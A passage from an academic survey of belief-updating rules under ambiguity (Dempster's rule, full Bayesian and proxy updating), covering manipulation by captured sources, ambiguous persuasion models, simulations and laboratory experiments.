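Eichberger and colleagues proved that one application of Dempster's rule reduces α to 0, whatever it was before. The geometric rule, which they call the optimistic rule, raises it to 1. Full Bayesian updating leaves α unchanged and changes only δ. They consider this a strong argument for full Bayesian updating, since a person's attitude to uncertainty should not change because of news, any more than their attitude to risk does.

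A ticket that pays 1 if a fair coin lands heads shows how large the effect is. Let δ be 0.2 and α be 0.5, so the ticket is worth 0.50. The agent then learns the answer to an unrelated question on which its distribution gave even odds.

| Rule | δ afterwards | α afterwards | Value of the ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Geometric rule | 0.20 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Full Bayesian updating | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

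The values are the same whichever answer the agent hears. Under Dempster's rule, the agent compares its options as if the best outcome lay outside the event. All its optimism then applies to that imaginary outcome, leaving only pessimism about what can still happen. Under the geometric rule, the agent imagines the worst outcome outside the event, which leaves only optimism about what can still happen.

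Treating the report as bad news made the agent too trusting in the captured-source case, but here it makes the agent too pessimistic. In both cases, the agent applies part of its attitude to uncertainty to whether the news would arrive, and only the rest to judging the ticket.

The effect builds up. After ten unrelated answers, each with even odds, an agent using Dempster's rule values the ticket on the fair coin at about 0.004, and one using the geometric rule values it at 0.996. The full Bayesian agent still values it at 0.50, but only because its α is exactly one half. Its δ has risen to 0.996, so it has almost no confidence left in its own distribution. A full Bayesian agent that started as a pure pessimist would value the ticket at about 0.002, no better than under Dempster's rule.

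*Do Bayesians learn their way out of ambiguity?* (2011) reaches a similar conclusion about learning from large samples. With neo-additive beliefs, the agent's ambiguity grows with experience under all three rules. So Eichberger and colleagues' result counts against Dempster's rule for agents that began with some optimism, but it doesn't show that full Bayesian updating works well for them.

### A rule under which not all news can be bad

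Gul and Pesendorfer (2018), in *Evaluating Ambiguous Random Variables and Updating by Proxy*, turned the complaint into a condition that, in their phrase, not all news can be bad news. If an agent would value a bet at no more than *c* after every possible piece of news, it should value the bet at no more than *c* now.

Both leading rules break this condition. In one example, someone draws a ball that is equally likely to be marked *k* or *u*, then draws a second ball from the urn with the matching letter. Urn K holds two red and two green balls. Urn U holds four balls, with at least one of each colour. The agent sees only the colour of the second ball and has a bet that pays 1 if the first was marked *k*.

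The bet is worth 1/2 beforehand. If the second ball is red, an agent using Dempster's rule supposes that urn U held three red balls and one green, which makes *u* more likely and reduces the value of the bet to 2/5. If the ball is green, the agent supposes that urn U held three green balls and one red, and the value again falls to 2/5. A maxmin agent that updates every prior also values the bet at 2/5 in both cases.

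The captured source gives a similar result for a ticket that pays 1 if the source is honest. Under either rule, the ticket is worth 0.80 before the report and 0.67 after it, whether the report is "H" or "not-H".

Gul and Pesendorfer added three conditions that they say the existing rules already meet:

- An agent whose mass all lies on one set of states responds to an event by keeping the part of the set inside it.
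- Updating a mixture of two beliefs gives a mixture of the two updated beliefs.
- The names of the states make no difference.

They proved that only one rule for belief functions meets all four conditions. Under this rule, which they call proxy updating, the agent divides each mass among the possible reports before it conditions. Each report gets a share of a set's mass in proportion to the number of the set's states in which the source sends that report:

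share of m(D) that goes to report B = m(D) × (number of states in both D and B) / (number of states in D).

The agent then keeps the shares for the report it received and rescales them. Because it makes the same division whichever report arrives, it never assumes one adversary when the report is "H" and a different one when the report is "not-H".

In the three prisoners puzzle, the 1/3 mass on "A lives" is split equally between two states, one for each name the guard might give, so each state gets 1/6. After the guard says "B", A's chance of living is (1/6)/(1/6 + 1/3) = 1/3, and the sure loss disappears. In the captured-source example, half the mass on each captured state goes to each report. The probability of capture stays at 0.20, and the probability of H after the report "H" is 0.41/0.50 = 0.82.

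A Bayesian who expected adversaries to toss a fair coin would give the same answer, and it has the same weakness. An agent that pays up to 0.82 for the ticket loses more to liars than one that uses Dempster's rule and pays up to 0.767. Gul and Pesendorfer's condition keeps the agent's pessimism consistent, but it doesn't protect the agent against an adversary who is actually hostile.

The answer also depends on how finely the agent describes the source's options. Suppose the agent distinguishes a firm "H" from a hesitant "H" but conditions only on the word. A captured source then has three options, two of which are "H", and the probability of H after "H" falls from 0.82 to 0.80. Gul and Pesendorfer note that without the condition about names, the agent could weight the states unequally and still satisfy the other three conditions. But choosing those weights in effect means choosing values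 for *a* and *b*, as a Bayesian would.

Their condition also allows all news to be good. They defend this with a bet on a fair coin and a ball of unknown colour, which pays if the ball is blue and the coin lands heads, or if the ball is green and the coin lands tails. If the agent sees the ball first, it has an even chance of winning whatever the colour, but if it sees the coin first, it is left with a bet on a single colour from an urn whose mix of colours is unknown, which it likes less. On this view, learning the ball's colour is good news either way, because the coin toss still to come removes the ambiguity. Proxy updating therefore gives the boxer a probability of 1/2 as well.

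The rules differ most when a source sends a long message. Gul and Pesendorfer consider a source that sends a string of yes-or-no signals but has a small probability of being captured, in which case it could send any string. Suppose the source sends 100 signals and the probability of capture is one in a billion. An honest source says "H" each time with probability 2/3 if H is true and 1/3 if H is false.

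An honest source has at most about a 2.5 in a billion billion chance of sending any particular string, but an adversary who had chosen that string would be certain to send it. An agent using Dempster's rule therefore becomes practically sure that the source is captured, whatever string it receives, and leaves H at its prior probability. For a full Bayesian agent, the probability of H ranges from almost 0 to almost 1.

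Under proxy updating, the agent treats a captured source as if it had picked a string at random. In the long run the agent learns whether H is true, unless the share of "H" signals settles between about 0.42 and 0.58, where it keeps its prior. This is much more sensible if the real danger is a broken instrument than if it is an adversary, who can send a string in which two-thirds of the signals are "H" and the agent will believe it.

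### What defenders of Dempster's rule say

The usual defence is that these examples apply a rule meant for revision to a case that calls only for focusing. The prisoners puzzle supports this. Suppose A had asked the guard "Will B die?" and the guard had to answer truthfully. A's chance of living would be 1/2 if he said yes and 0 if he said no, which averages to 1/3 when weighted by the probability of each answer. Dempster's rule gives the right result for a guard who had to answer a question about B. The sure loss appears only because A also treats "C will die" as an answer to a question about C, when the guard was choosing between the two names.

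This defence explains the error well, but an adversary who chooses what to report is like the guard who picks a name. The agent could use the rule safely only if it knew that the source could not choose what to report, and then it would have little reason to fear manipulation.

Another reply, from Gong and Meng, is that a sure loss is unacceptable if lower and upper probabilities are prices, but may be harmless if the intervals are estimates, since statisticians often derive two valid confidence intervals that do not overlap. Shafer's refusal to treat belief functions as bounds on true probabilities suggests a similar reply. The prisoner is a difficult case for both replies because his degree of belief is exactly 1/3 before the guard speaks and exactly 1/2 afterwards, so there is no interval to interpret. If he acts on these numbers, he will be willing to make both trades.

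Pei Wang (1994) argues in *A Defect in Dempster-Shafer Theory* that giving up the link with probability also causes problems. Suppose each outcome of a repeated experiment counts as a separate, equally weighted piece of evidence for or against H, and the agent combines them by Dempster's rule. As the evidence accumulates, its degree of belief in H approaches 1 whether 51% or 99% of the outcomes are favourable. Wang concludes that the theory cannot both represent chances as degrees of belief and use Dempster's rule to combine evidence. The criticism is strong if H is the claim that the next trial will succeed. It is weaker if H is a fixed fact, such as whether a source is captured, because a Bayesian would also become nearly certain after enough independent signals with a slight majority on one side.

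A defender can also soften the rule with a threshold like Kovach's, which Augustin and Schollmeyer suggest as a compromise because it still lets the agent learn from ignorance. In the prisoners puzzle, if the guard says "B", a threshold of 0.9 keeps only guards who name B at least 80% of the time when they could name either B or C. A's chance of living is then between 0.44 and 0.50. The range is the same after "C", so the bookmaker can still guarantee that the agent loses money. The sure loss disappears only when the threshold is 0.75 or lower, because the agent then keeps the guard who tosses a fair coin. To choose such a threshold, the agent has to know in advance which guards it would be a mistake to rule out.

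## Whether caution protects against a manipulator who knows the rule

Van Ommen and colleagues claim that minimax prediction limits expected loss, which suggests a test for the other updating rules. An updating rule protects the agent if it guarantees a minimum expected payoff under every reporting rule in its set, and if that minimum is at least as high as what the agent could guarantee by ignoring the source. Without this comparison, the test would be too easy to pass, because no agent can lose more than it stakes.

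A manipulator who learns how the agent updates still cannot push the agent below such a floor. He can use that knowledge to pick the reporting rule that hurts the agent most, but the floor already takes that rule into account.

Keeping the best advance plan always passes, because ignoring the report was one of the plans the agent could have chosen. Full Bayesian updating passes if the agent holds no other bets and would have declined the offer without a report, because the agent then accepts only bets that are favourable under every prior. Minimax prediction passes for the loss function used to calculate it. Dempster's rule fails in general. Ordinary conditioning on a guess about the adversary also fails in general, unless the guess is pessimistic enough for the decision.

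### How the floor changes with the probability of capture

Suppose that, after hearing the source that may be captured, the agent can buy a ticket that costs 0.45 and pays 1 if H is true. If the probability of capture is *c*, the lowest probability of H after a report of "H" is 0.9(1 − *c*), and Dempster's rule gives (0.9 + 0.1*c*)/(1 + *c*). The last three columns show the expected gain that each rule guarantees, calculated before the report is heard.

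| Probability of capture | Lowest probability of H after "H" | Dempster's rule after "H" | Guarantee from keeping the plan | Guarantee from full Bayesian updating | Guarantee from Dempster's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.180 | 0.180 | 0.180 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| 0.444 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.050 | 0 | −0.045 |

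In the first two rows, all three agents buy only after "H", so the choice of rule makes no difference. Once the probability of capture passes 0.39, the best plan is to buy the ticket whatever the source says, which guarantees 0.05. The full Bayesian agent keeps listening to the source and earns less than that, although it never loses money on average. The agent using Dempster's rule does lose money if adversaries lie.

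An agent using Dempster's rule never treats the report "H" as evidence against H. Its probability for H stays above one half until capture is certain, even though the report counts against H if adversaries lie and the probability of capture is above 4/9. Above that threshold, the full Bayesian agent becomes unwilling to bet on H at even odds, but it doesn't bet against H either, since H might still be very probable.

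### When the agent misjudges the probability of capture

These floors hold only if the agent has the right value of *c*. Suppose it assumes 0.2, the truth is 0.5, and adversaries always lie. After "H", the probability of H is then 0.45. A full Bayesian agent will pay up to 0.72 for the ticket, and a seller who knows this can charge that much, so the agent loses 0.27 on average. Under Dempster's rule it will pay up to 0.767 and can lose 0.32. The choice of rule therefore changes the loss by about 0.05 per ticket, less than a fifth of the loss from misjudging *c*. Sticking to a plan made in advance doesn't help, because an agent with no other bets would also plan to pay up to 0.72.

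The opposite mistake is also costly, though harder to notice. An agent that assumes 0.5 when the true value is 0.2 refuses to pay 0.46 for a ticket worth at least 0.72.

The agent can restore the floor by including the uncertainty about *c* in its set of priors. If it allows for any probability of capture up to 0.5, full Bayesian updating gives H a probability between 0.45 and 0.95 after the source reports "H". The agent can then no longer lose money on average by buying, if the true value is in that range. But it would have paid 0.50 for the ticket before hearing from the source and will now pay only 0.45, so a report in favour of H makes it less willing to bet on H.

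A single report tells the agent little about whether the source is captured. Noor and Yang describe an agent that becomes suspicious when it gets a message an honest source would rarely send. One "H" is never that unusual, but a long run of them can be.

### Repeated reports

Suppose the agent hears "H" several times about the same question, and an honest source's errors are independent from one report to the next. It matters a great deal whether the reports come from different sources, each captured independently with probability 0.2, or from one source that is either honest throughout or captured throughout. With one source and *n* reports of "H", the lowest probability of H is

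0.8 × 0.9^*n* / (0.8 × 0.9^*n* + 0.8 × 0.1^*n* + 0.2).

The final 0.2 in the denominator stands for an adversary who always says "H" if H is false and never says it if H is true.

| Reports, all of them "H" | Separate sources, lowest probability of H | One source, lowest probability of H | One source, Dempster's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
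| 10 | above 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| 20 | above 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The figures for separate sources hold even if the captured ones coordinate their answers, as long as the capture of one source does not make the capture of another more likely. When all the reports come from a single source, the second report raises the lowest probability of H slightly and every later one reduces it. An honest source that is right 90% of the time would make two mistakes in twenty reports on average and has only a 12% chance of making none, so perfect agreement suggests an adversary. From the fourteenth report on, the lowest probability of H is below one half.

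To use the right column, the agent must know where each report came from. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) distinguishes source-aware learning, where the agent sees how each piece of information was generated, from source-blind learning, where it sees only the content. Readers of aggregated ratings and generated summaries are often source-blind. A cautious reader who finds three statements of "H" in a summary, and can't rule out that they all come from one source, should use 0.74 rather than 0.94.

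A careful adversary will include some mistakes. If the agent considers only the number of "H" reports, 18 out of 20 gives a lowest probability of 0.53, compared with 0.33 for a perfect score. The 0.53 is still a valid lower bound because it allows for an adversary who knows that 18 is the most convincing number and always produces it.

If the agent also considers the order of the reports, the same evidence becomes almost useless. An honest source would produce any particular sequence with 18 correct reports about 0.15% of the time, while some adversary in the set would be certain to send it. The lowest probability of H drops to 0.006. An agent that updates every prior can therefore do better by ignoring part of what it heard, which a Bayesian with a single prior never needs to do.

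The situation is different when each report concerns a new question. According to *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* (2026), a receiver who tracks how often each message arrives can restrict a repeat sender as much as if the sender had partly committed to a reporting rule in a one-shot game. Suppose H is true half the time. An adversary who always says "H" can be detected because he says it twice as often as an honest source would. But one who always lies also says "H" half the time, so the receiver can catch him only by learning the true answers to at least some of the questions.

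### Messages that a sender makes ambiguous on purpose

The captured source example assumes that the agent doesn't know the reporting rule, but a manipulator can also create this ignorance. *Ambiguous Persuasion* (Beauchêne, Li and Li, 2018) studies a sender who designs the evidence, like the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, but who can also leave it unclear which of several tests produced the result. The receiver updates every prior and then follows the maxmin rule.

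In their main example, a drug company wants a physician to prescribe its brand-name drug instead of a cheap generic. The brand-name drug always works, but the generic may not. Suppose, for illustration, that an effective treatment is worth 10, an ineffective one is worth 0, and the brand-name drug costs 6 more than the generic. If the generic is ineffective with probability 0.3, prescribing it is worth 7 on average, while prescribing the brand-name drug is worth 4. The physician switches only if she thinks the generic is ineffective with probability at least 0.6.

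With an ordinary test, the company can persuade her half the time. The test reports "ineffective" for every ineffective generic and for 2/7 of the effective ones, so that result makes her just willing to switch.

With an ambiguous test, the company can persuade the physician every time. It prepares two tests, both perfectly accurate, but the second has its labels reversed, so that "effective" means ineffective. A third party draws a ball from an Ellsberg urn to decide which test to run, and neither the company nor the physician learns which ball was drawn. A result of "effective" means that the generic certainly works if the first test was run and certainly fails if the second was. A result of "ineffective" means the reverse. Either way, the physician's probability that the generic works ranges from 0 to 1. In the worst case the generic is worth nothing to her, so she prescribes the brand-name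 drug and gets a payoff of 4.

Here an interested third party exploits dilation. The two tests behave like a captured source that either always tells the truth or always lies. Full Bayesian updating fails to protect the physician, because she would have got 7 on average by ignoring the result, whichever test the third party ran.

Rules that looked worse against liars do better here. A physician with a single prior who thought the two tests equally likely would learn nothing from the result and keep prescribing the generic. A physician who used maximum likelihood updating would also keep prescribing it. Because an effective generic is more common than an ineffective one, she would conclude that the labels were correct if the result was "effective" and reversed if it was "ineffective".

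Beauchêne and colleagues prove a more general result about ambiguous tests, a method their paper describes as "muddying the waters". Suppose the sender prefers the same action in every state, and that action also gives the receiver the best worst-case payoff. The sender can then get the receiver to choose it every time, even if the receiver would never have chosen it without the message, which no unambiguous test can do.

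Their sender is also averse to ambiguity, but they show that he can use synonyms to remove it for himself while leaving it in place for the receiver. In a second example, the company sells an old drug and a new one. It gets 1 if the physician prescribes the new drug, 0 for the old one and −1 for a competitor's. The best unambiguous test gives the company an average of 1/2. The company can also combine two tests so that the physician's choices give it 2/3 if the third party runs the first test and 1/2 if the third party runs the second.

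To guarantee itself close to 2/3, the company writes every result in two wordings. It runs the first test, say, 99% of the time and the second 1%. The urn decides only which wording goes with which test, so the company expects about 0.665 whichever ball is drawn. The physician can't tell from the wording which test produced her result. Because she updates every prior, she considers both tests in full, even though she knows the second is rarely used. An agent that dropped priors that made its evidence improbable would discard the second test and would not be fooled.

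Caution can also deprive the receiver of information that the sender would have given a Bayesian. In another example from the same paper, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The sender wants the receiver to choose that number, but the receiver wants to choose a fixed amount above it. A sender facing a Bayesian would reveal the number exactly. Against a receiver who updates every prior, the sender's best test within a simple class of ambiguous tests reveals only which of several equal intervals contains the number. The message could mean either that the number is at the bottom of the interval or that it is anywhere above the bottom. The receiver guards against both possibilities by aiming a third of the way up the interval instead of halfway, and then adds her fixed amount. This brings her choice closer to what the sender wants.

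A receiver who anticipated this might refuse to listen. The physician in the first example would refuse if she could, because the test result lowers her expected payoff from 7 to 4. But the sender can often make listening worthwhile by mixing the ambiguous test with an informative one. In one game, the best unambiguous test gives the sender a payoff of 1/2. An ambiguous test can raise that to 5/9 even if it must leave every possible receiver no worse off than with no test, and to 3/4 if only the actual receiver must agree to listen.

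### Receivers who keep an advance plan

The physician's choice is bad only when she judges it before seeing the test result. Once she has the result, she does not know whether the generic works. *Ambiguous Persuasion* (Cheng 2020), a reply with the same main title, therefore lets the receiver see the possible tests, choose an action for each result in advance, and stick to that plan.

In the example, a voter chooses between the status quo, which is worth 0, and a new policy, which is equally likely to be worth 1 or −0.5. A politician wants her to keep the status quo. He can get this result three quarters of the time with an unambiguous test, and every time with a pair of tests with opposite labels if the voter updates every prior. But under both tests in the pair, a plan to choose the new policy whatever the result is worth 0.25, while a plan to keep the status quo is worth 0. A voter who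 keeps to her plan therefore chooses the new policy every time, and the politician would have done better with an unambiguous test.

Cheng proves that this holds generally when both sides use the maxmin rule. The argument has two steps:

- The receiver's best plan against a set of tests is also a best plan against some single test in the set (or a mixture of tests, which the set includes). This follows from the minimax theorem, which guarantees that the receiver's maxmin problem has a worst case to which her plan is the right answer.
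- If the sender announces that single test instead of the whole set, the receiver can follow the same plan. The sender judges the set by its worst member, so he does at least as well with the single test.

All the gains that Beauchêne and colleagues found for such a sender therefore come from the receiver departing from her plan. Cheng's theorem covers many other kinds of ambiguity-averse receiver, and the original paper also extends it to receivers who begin with a set of priors about the state. But Cheng (2025), in *Ambiguous Persuasion with Prior Ambiguity*, says that the original argument does not apply directly to that extension, because different priors may be worst for different tests. The note proves the result for two states and two actions and leaves the general case open.

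The theorem requires a sender who judges by the worst case. *Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication* (Cheng, Klibanoff and colleagues, 2024, last revised November 2026) drops this assumption. In its model, players assign each test a probability, but an ambiguity-averse player acts as if the worse tests were more likely than those probabilities imply. The sender still never gains from ambiguity if the receiver has only two possible actions, but he can gain if the receiver has three or more.

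They illustrate this with a bank regulator and an investor. The banks are equally likely to be in good or bad health. The investor can make either of two productive investments, one suited to each state, or speculate against the banks. Speculation pays off for him only if the banks are in bad health, and it always harms the regulator. The regulator would like to tell the investor the truth, but he will speculate if he becomes more than 80% sure that the banks are in bad health.

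The best unambiguous stress test has the same effect as a lottery that runs a fully informative test 75% of the time and otherwise runs an uninformative one that always reports bad health. It gives the regulator an average payoff of 1.25. If the lottery is ambiguous, a cautious investor acts as if the uninformative test were more likely than it is. He takes a report of bad health less seriously, so the regulator can run the informative test more often without setting off speculation. For one degree of caution, the probability of the informative test rises to 78%, and the regulator's average payoff rises to 1.28. The investor is also better off than with the unambiguous test.

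A sender can gain from ambiguity without harming the receiver. Cheng and colleagues point out that a receiver who keeps her plan is never worse off than with no communication, while one who reconsiders after each message can end up worse off.

They also show that the sender's gain disappears if he already knows which test will run and the receiver knows that he does. Whichever test he knows is coming, he could offer the best unambiguous test instead, so he must get at least what that would give him. But the receiver's response is a best response to some mixture of the tests, so the sender's average over that mixture can't be higher than this amount. This matters for a captured source because an adversary normally knows his own habits. To benefit in this way from ambiguity against a plan-keeper, he would have to leave part of his behaviour to something outside his control.

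Keeping a plan is easiest when something holds the agent to it. Cheng mentions insurance policies and other contracts that both sides sign before they know the facts, and agents who delegate the decision or program an algorithm to carry it out. Before she reads the result, the physician needs to know that someone may have reversed the labels. If the company raises that possibility only afterwards, she has to work out what she would have planned had she known, and she may not think to do so.

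### Persuading the agent to do nothing

Many manipulators can get what they want without making the agent believe anything false. A company that wants to delay a regulation, or a suspect who wants to avoid a conviction, only needs the other side not to act. An agent that updates every prior is vulnerable to such manipulators because they can widen its interval until it takes the safe option.

The example Lin and Payró use to introduce their theory shows how little it can take to keep a cautious person from acting. A policy-maker is considering a costly safety measure, and a study has found that it reduces accidents. If the researchers did the study properly, she should adopt the measure. If their sample was too small, the result is meaningless. Suppose she initially thought the measure had a 1/2 chance of working, a proper study is right 90% of the time, and the measure is worth its cost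 if the probability that it works is above 0.6. If her set of possibilities includes both kinds of study, that probability ranges from 0.5 to 0.9, and she does nothing.

Lin and Payró's axiom Default to Certainty requires this, so an opponent of the measure only has to get one unfavourable possibility into her set, without showing that it is likely. A Bayesian who thought there was a 5% chance that the study was meaningless would put the probability that the measure works at 88% and adopt it. To stop her, the opponent would have to persuade her that the chance was at least 75%.

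An adversary who controls the source can also discredit a true claim by repeating it. Suppose H is true and he wants to stop the agent from acting on it. If the source says "H" once, a full Bayesian agent will pay 0.45 for the ticket. If it says "H" twenty times, the lowest probability of H falls to 0.33 and the agent refuses.

Whether caution helps or harms the agent here depends on who benefits from the safe option. Cheng and colleagues examine games in which the receiver has a default action, typically a buyer's option to walk away. The sender likes this action least, and the receiver abandons it only when sufficiently sure of the state. If the buyer reconsiders after each message, a seller can't gain from ambiguous messages when walking away is the safe option, but can when one of the products is the safe option and the buyer dislikes ambiguity enough. A buyer who reconsiders is therefore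 well protected against a seller who wants him to take a risk, but poorly protected against one who wants him to avoid it. If the buyer instead sticks to a plan made in advance and there are two or more products, the seller can sometimes gain from ambiguity even when walking away is safe.

The agent could require some evidence before it adds a new reporting rule to its set, or drop rules under which its evidence was very unlikely. Both make it harder to create doubt, but they also give a patient adversary a chance to keep his own rule out of the set.

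Keeping to a plan made in advance reduces the damage a manipulator can do but doesn't eliminate it. When the ticket costs 0.45, an agent that keeps its plans would buy without any report, so doubts about the source can at most return it to buying. When the ticket costs 0.60, the agent buys only after a trustworthy report. Anyone who can raise its estimate of the probability that the source is captured from 0.2 to above 1/3 will stop it from buying, as they would a full Bayesian agent. If the source was honest, the agent has then passed up a ticket worth 0.90 that cost 0.60.

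## What simulations and experiments show

The physician who gives up a cheap drug because someone may have reversed a test's labels is a purely theoretical example. Researchers have also simulated some of the updating rules on computers and paid people to respond to doubtful messages in laboratory experiments.

### Betting on a coin of unknown bias

Radzvilas, Peden and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison of imprecise Bayesianism and Dempster–Shafer theory for automated decisions*, compared full Bayesian updating with Dempster's rule of combination in a betting game. Each game has five tosses of a biased coin. After seeing four of them, the player can buy a ticket, sell one or decline to bet. The ticket pays 1 if the fifth toss lands heads, and the computer picks its price at random between 0 and 1. Players start with no information about the bias and keep a record of every toss from one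 game to the next. For each of five biases, from 10% heads to 90%, the computer ran 1,000 tests of 1,000 games each.

One player, nicknamed Stan, is an ordinary Bayesian who starts by treating every bias as equally likely. The imprecise Bayesian players start with a set of priors that give heads probabilities from 0.01 to 0.99, and update each one. The Dempster–Shafer players start with a mass of 0.01 on heads, 0.01 on tails and 0.98 on "either". The last two kinds of player also need a rule for choosing, and Radzvilas and colleagues tried seven, including maxmin.

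| Player | Probability of heads after 24 heads in 25 tosses | Games without a bet, out of 1,000 (90% heads) |
|---|---|---|
| Stan | 0.93 | 0 |
| Imprecise Bayesian, maxmin rule | 0.200 to 0.984 | 76.7 |
| Dempster–Shafer, maxmin rule | 0.206 to 0.976 | 75.7 |

The imprecise Bayesian and Dempster–Shafer players performed "approximately identically" with every choice rule and every bias. Neither matched Stan, the benchmark. Their intervals narrowed slowly, and a maxmin player declines to bet whenever the price falls inside its interval.

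By declining bets out of caution, the maxmin player gives up a small share of the available profit over a whole test but a large share at the start. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time and prices are spread evenly, a player who knew the bias would expect to win about 410 over 1,000 games. By a rough calculation, the maxmin player gives up about 8 of that. In the first five games, however, it gives up about three quarters of the available profit.

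The tie between the two updating rules is weak evidence that they are equally good, because the design almost guaranteed a tie. The Dempster–Shafer players used the imprecise Bayesian's interval to convert the tosses into masses, then combined these masses with a starting opinion that was 98% ignorance. Such a weak opinion hardly changes the masses, so the resulting interval is only 1% to 2% narrower than the imprecise Bayesian's, however many tosses the player has seen. The players also never dropped priors that made the evidence unlikely, and dropping such priors is what makes Dempster's rule behave so differently with the captured source.

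The rule for choosing mattered more. Players who gave most weight to the best case earned the most, and maxmin players earned the least. Maxmin players were also more likely than the optimists to be losing money overall, because every player loses some bets and needs profits from other bets to cover them. The players who did worst at avoiding losses followed a permissive rule much like the one Bradley and Steele prefer, and chose at random among the options it allowed. With a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, they sometimes bet on tails until their intervals narrowed. A version that chose optimistically among those options earned much more.

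No source in this simulation was adversarial. Every player saw every toss, and the prices came from a random number generator rather than from a seller who knew the coin. Suppose instead that a seller tosses a fair coin and hides half of the tails. Two thirds of the tosses he shows are heads, so Stan soon pays up to 0.67 for a ticket worth 0.50. After 300 visible tosses, the imprecise Bayesian's lower probability is still 0.50, so a maxmin player does not overpay. After 1,000 it is 0.61. The wide interval only delays the mistake, because the set of priors covers the coin's bias but not the seller's reporting rule.

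### Ambiguous evidence in social networks

Grabisch and Yasar (2024), in *Frequentist belief update under ambiguous evidence in social networks*, also worked with masses, but they thought Dempster's rule of combination made people too easy to persuade. Suppose a listener puts 0.01 on "yes" and 0.99 on "no", and meets someone who is certain of "yes". The rule makes the listener certain of "yes" too, because it drops the conflicting 0.99. A manipulator would only need to claim certainty. If the listener instead discounts the testimony, treating the speaker as 80% reliable, "yes" ends up with about 0.05.

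Grabisch and Yasar replaced the rule with a running average. After *t* pieces of evidence,

new mass = (*t* × old mass + mass from the latest evidence) / (*t* + 1).

No single message can then convert anyone, but repeated messages still can. A listener who starts out certain of "no" and hears "yes" nine times assigns "yes" a probability of 0.9.

In one version of the rule, people divide an ambiguous message among its possible meanings in proportion to what they already believe. Suppose one voter starts with masses of 0.6 on the left party, 0.2 on the centre and 0.2 on the right, while another starts with 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. After both hear evidence that favours "left or centre", the first voter's mass on the left and the second voter's mass on the centre each rise from 0.6 to 0.675. The two voters now differ more about the left than they did before hearing the same message.

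Grabisch and Yasar simulated three situations. In one, nature keeps sending signals about a true state, some of them ambiguous. The other two concern an ethical issue and support for left, centre and right parties, and have no true state. They conclude that their approach can reproduce polarization, as well as networks in which people ignore opinions too far from their own. This only modestly supports their rule, since Noor and Yang's Bayesian listeners can also diverge after hearing the same honest source. The only source reporting on a true state in the simulations is nature, whose signals are not strategic.

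### Do people keep their plans?

In *A Dynamic Ellsberg Urn Experiment*, Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort (2009) tested whether people keep the plans they make in advance. They showed 90 people in Mannheim a bucket of 30 balls, 10 of them yellow and the rest blue or green in unknown proportions. Each person chose between a bet on "yellow or green" and one on "blue or green", and then between a bet on yellow and one on blue. The participants answered both questions again assuming the ball was not green. Each correct bet paid €4.

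A dynamically consistent person makes the same choices the second time. Economists call a person consequentialist if only what can still happen affects the choice, so a consequentialist who picks yellow in one of the later questions also picks "yellow or green" in the other. Someone who is ambiguity averse, meaning that they prefer known odds, cannot be both in this experiment. After dropping six people who were indifferent, Dominiak and colleagues counted:

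| | Ambiguity averse | Ambiguity neutral | Ambiguity seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both principles | – | 21 | – |
| Consequentialist only | 35 | 3 | 6 |
| Dynamically consistent only | 6 | – | 0 |
| Neither | 5 | 8 | 0 |

Overall, 77% of participants were consequentialist and 32% were dynamically consistent. Random answers would have produced rates of 50% and 25%. Among participants who were not ambiguity neutral, only 12% were dynamically consistent, which is below chance.

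People's choices also show which updating rule they followed. After learning that the ball is not green, an ambiguity-averse person who updates every prior (full Bayesian updating) bets on yellow, while one who uses maximum likelihood updating bets on blue. Of the 35 ambiguity-averse consequentialists, 83% bet on yellow. Cohen, Gilboa, Jaffray and Schmeidler found a similar preference for full Bayesian updating in 2000, using hypothetical payments.

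The evidence against plan-keeping is weaker than these figures suggest. People answered all four questions on one sheet before anybody drew a ball. In the two later questions, the experimenters promised to put any green ball back and draw again until another colour came up, so a green ball could not pay anyone. Even a careful planner could treat those questions as new bets and choose yellow both times, which would look like breaking a plan.

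Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2020) later reached a similar result with a different procedure in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism Under Ambiguity*. They asked people to choose both before and after receiving a signal. About a third were ambiguity averse, and most of these were consequentialist, with violations of dynamic consistency about twice as common as violations of consequentialism.

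Ambiguity-neutral people were not always Bayesian either. In the Mannheim experiment, 11 of the 32 broke at least one principle once they had to assume the ball wasn't green, although a single prior could explain their earlier choices. Suleymanov cites this finding to support his own updating rule.

### Messages that may be reversed

Shishkin and Ortoleva (2019), in *Ambiguous Information and Dilation*, nearly re-created the physician's problem. They asked 91 Princeton students to value a $20 bet on the colour of a ball from an urn with 50 balls of each of two colours. A computer then told each student which colour it had drawn. A chip from a bag of unknown composition determined whether the message was true or reversed.

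Under full Bayesian updating, the probability of winning dilates from one half to a wide interval, whichever colour the message names. Maximum likelihood updating does the same here, because the two messages are equally likely under every prior. Under either rule, ambiguity-averse students should value the bet less after any message and pay to avoid hearing one.

Of the 35 ambiguity-averse students in the analysis, 57% did not change their valuation, 31% lowered it and 11% raised it. About half valued the message at zero, and 37% would have paid to avoid it. Students who preferred unknown odds raised their valuation by an average of $2.20, but there were only 17 of them.

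Beauchêne and colleagues' drug company would have had little success with most of these students. Shishkin and Ortoleva suggest that the students may have been following a plan made in advance or a rule similar to proxy updating, or that they may have ignored messages that could only do harm. Ignoring such messages would also explain why people appear to keep their plans in this experiment but not in the Mannheim one, where the message "not green" ruled out a colour for certain and was harder to dismiss.

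*Reacting to ambiguous messages* (Kellner, Le Quement and Riener, 2022) describes a 2020 study by Kops and Pasichnichenko that found contrary evidence. People chose between two options that both came with a dilating signal. The signal mattered only for the second option, which paid slightly more in every state. People preferred the first option and, given a further choice, preferred not to receive the signal.

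Kellner and colleagues' own experiment used messages that were partly useful. The subject guesses a number that a computer has picked between 0 and 100, and earns more the closer the guess is. A star means the number is below 50, and a cross or a hash means it is 50 or above. One of these last two symbols stands for numbers from 50 up to a known cutoff and the other for numbers above it, but a ball drawn from an urn of unknown composition decides which is which.

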